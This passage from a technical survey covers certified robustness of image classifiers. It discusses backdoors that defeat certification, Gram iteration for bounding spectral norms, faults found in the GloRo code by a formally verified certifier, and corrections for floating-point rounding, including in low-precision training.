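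Certified accuracy is usually computed on clean images. It correctly measures how often an attacker cannot change the label, but it overstates how often a system that refuses uncertified inputs will answer under attack.

An attacker with access to training can do more damage. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes a backdoor that makes certification fail whenever the input contains a trigger, while accuracy and certified robustness on ordinary inputs stay normal. On MNIST, the trigger lowered certified robustness by up to 85 percentage points. Poisoning only the training data had a similar effect. Certifying a clean image at twice the perturbation budget protects it only against triggers no larger than that budget.

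### From a theorem to a program

A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but a false certificate is worse because the user has reason to trust it. The proof behind the certified radius assumes that $K_{ji}$ is a true upper bound and that the scores are exact real numbers, and a program can violate both assumptions.

The power method underestimates spectral norms when it stops early, and the errors compound across layers. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 1% too low, their product is nearly 10% too low. For the cat photograph, underestimating $L_h$ by 10% raises the radius from 0.9 to 1.0, so a margin-based certifier would wrongly accept the photograph at a budget of 0.95. A classifier with an extra class would make the same mistake, because the extra class would score 2.86 instead of 3.2, which is below the 3.0 for "cat".

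Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. Starting with $M_0=M$, it repeatedly computes $M_{k+1}=M_k^\top M_k$. Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. After $n$ steps, therefore,

$$\|M\|\ \le\ \|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and repeated squaring makes the largest one dominate the sum. For singular values of 3 and 1, as in the power method example, the bounds after zero, one and two steps are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.00006. Stopping early now gives a radius that is too small, which loses some certificates but never produces a false one.

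The iteration is needed because the plain Frobenius norm is far too loose. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined networks on which it overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product over all layers by a factor of at least ten thousand.

### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks proofs about code. The verifier proved that whenever their routine certifies an output, every input within the budget gets the same label. The proof takes a few standard mathematical facts as axioms, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. All calculations use exact fractions. To stop the fractions from growing, each step of Gram iteration rescales the matrix and cuts its entries to 16 decimal places, then adds a bound on the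 resulting error.

While preparing this work, they found three faults in the GloRo code:

- The power method has to rescale its vector as it runs, and the code did this incorrectly. For networks with small weights, the resulting Lipschitz constants could be far too low.
- The certification routine accepted any output in which all the scores were equal, whatever the budget. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero.
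- With extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of zero, which implies an infinite radius.

Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the first fault on an ordinary MNIST network, after rescaling its weights with little effect on its true Lipschitz constants. At a budget of 1.58, the code gave the network a certified accuracy of 98.42%, but they found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the certified test images. The best GloRo network of 2021 had reached only 62.8% at this budget, so an informed reader would have doubted the 98.42% figure, but a smaller overstatement would be much harder to spot.

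The faults probably had little effect on the published GloRo results. Tobler and colleagues trained three networks in the normal way with the GloRo method and compared the GloRo code with the verified certifier. The verified certified accuracy was 95.40% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, 79.54% on Fashion MNIST at 0.25, and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141. The GloRo code's figures were at most 0.22 points higher. But the verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, so this comparison doesn't directly test the convolutional networks of 2021.

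That restriction is also the main practical limit. The CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of only 57.7%, and bounding its norms took hours, compared with 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST. Once the bounds exist, checking an output takes about 8 milliseconds. The certificates are tight on MNIST. The certifier proved 95.74% of test predictions stable, and attacks showed the true share is at most 1.72 points higher.

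These faults do not depend on how the network was trained. A certifier for a margin-trained network must compute the same spectral norms and compare the same gaps, so an error in either step would produce the same false certificates. The surrounding software could differ. GloRo's code builds the certificate into the network as an output, while a separate certifier is easier to replace with a verified one.

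### Rounding inside the network

Even the verified certifier's guarantee relies on the network calculating with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, usually 32-bit (float32), in which each operation can introduce a relative error of up to about $6\times10^{-8}$. A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant, because two extremely close inputs can still produce scores that differ by a fixed rounding error.

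The Lipschitz bound usually overestimates how much the scores can change, but the surplus does not always cover the rounding error. On the same three networks, Murray found inputs close to decision boundaries that the verified certifier accepted even though the float32 network gave a different label within the certified distance. These distances were only about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. At the usual budgets, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates.

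That reassuring result depends on the weights. Murray altered the networks to make their intermediate values, and therefore their rounding errors, very large without changing the Lipschitz constants. Accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. At the usual budgets, the search now found false certificates for 24 of the 9,549 certified MNIST images, 204 Fashion MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images (7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images). It may have missed others. A certifier based on real-number arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals.

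Murray's correction keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and adds separate allowances for rounding. Let $\hat m_i(x)$ be the lead over rival $i$ according to the scores that the float32 network actually produces. The input gets a certificate only if, for every rival,

$$\hat m_i(x)-\varepsilon K_{ji}-E_i^{\text{centre}}-E_i^{\text{ball}}>0.$$

The first allowance covers the difference between the computed and ideal leads at $x$, and the second covers the same difference at every other input within the budget. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz argument applies only to the ideal network. The proof goes from the computed scores at $x$ to the ideal scores at $x$, then to the ideal scores at the perturbed input, and finally to the computed scores there. In an extra-class network, the equivalent correction adds both allowances to rival $i$'s term in the score of $\bot$.

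The allowances come from a calculation that follows the rounding error through the network. If $D_{\ell-1}$ bounds the error entering layer $\ell$, the error leaving it is at most

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell,$$

where $\alpha_\ell$ is slightly more than the layer's spectral norm and $\beta_\ell$ is the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the values the layer receives. At each layer, the method also checks that no value can overflow, since the error formulas don't hold after an overflow.

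The table shows the loss in certified accuracy. EMNIST ByClass contains handwritten characters in 62 classes, and HIGGS is a physics data set with two classes. In the last column, the certifier also runs the network in float64, a 64-bit format, and uses measurements from those runs to tighten the allowances, which is practical before deployment.

| Data set | Budget | Clean | Rounding ignored | Corrected | Corrected, with measurements |
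|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy, and the measurements recover just over half of the loss. The EMNIST ByClass network has the same architecture and loses less than a point, so the architecture isn't responsible. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the lead required for robustness grows with the budget. A CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as its budget, compared with 35 times for EMNIST ByClass. Most of the lost certificates were probably true, because the search had found no false ones on the CIFAR-10 network at the usual budget. The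 allowances assume worst-case rounding errors, and real errors are usually much smaller.

The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate in Murray's collection and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual budgets. Murray also moved the main calculation of Gram iteration from exact fractions to float64 and bounded the rounding error, which cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that implements it does not, so the program could still contain a coding mistake of the kind found in GloRo.

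Verifiers that track neurons through the network have the same problem and can lose even more certified accuracy. Murray compared his method with ERAN, which also accounts for rounding. His setup counted only part of ERAN's float32 rounding, but ERAN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 41.26% to 3.00%. ERAN was proving robustness in the $\ell_\infty$ norm over a smaller set of perturbations, so the drop is more informative than the absolute accuracy.

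### Low-precision training

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant bits, so a single operation can be off by up to 0.4%. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson present bfloat16 training as a strength of the design, since LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format and had to use float32. Their certificates do not account for rounding error.

Training in low precision does not by itself make a certificate false. What matters is the finished weights and the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. But LipNeXt's certificates assume that every weight matrix is exactly orthogonal, and stored matrices are only approximately so. Its 32 blocks each multiply by three such matrices. If every multiplication could lengthen a vector by 0.1%, the whole chain could lengthen it by 10%, and the stated radii would be about 10% too large. Checking this is easy, because for any stored matrix $X$

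$$\|X\|^2\le1+\|X^\top X-I\|_F,$$

and the right-hand side takes one matrix product, which a certifier can compute in float64 with a bound on the error.

Rounding while the network runs is a harder problem. Murray's method certified nothing on any of his networks in float16, which is eight times more precise than bfloat16. Many processors reduce this error by adding up low-precision products in float32, but his theory does not yet cover that. It also doesn't cover LipNeXt's pooling layer, which computes squares and square roots.

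Float32 may not be precise enough for a proof either. A rough calculation with Murray's formulas, for matrices 2,048 wide with entries of typical size, gives a worst-case rounding error of about half the input's length after 96 multiplications. For a CIFAR-10 image that is about 14, whereas a certificate at 36/255 requires a lead of only 0.2. The actual errors would be far smaller, but a check corrected for the worst case could not certify anything. In float64 the same worst case falls below one ten-millionth. Running the finished network in float64 would therefore preserve almost all of its certificates, though users who need a guarantee would lose the speed of low-precision hardware.
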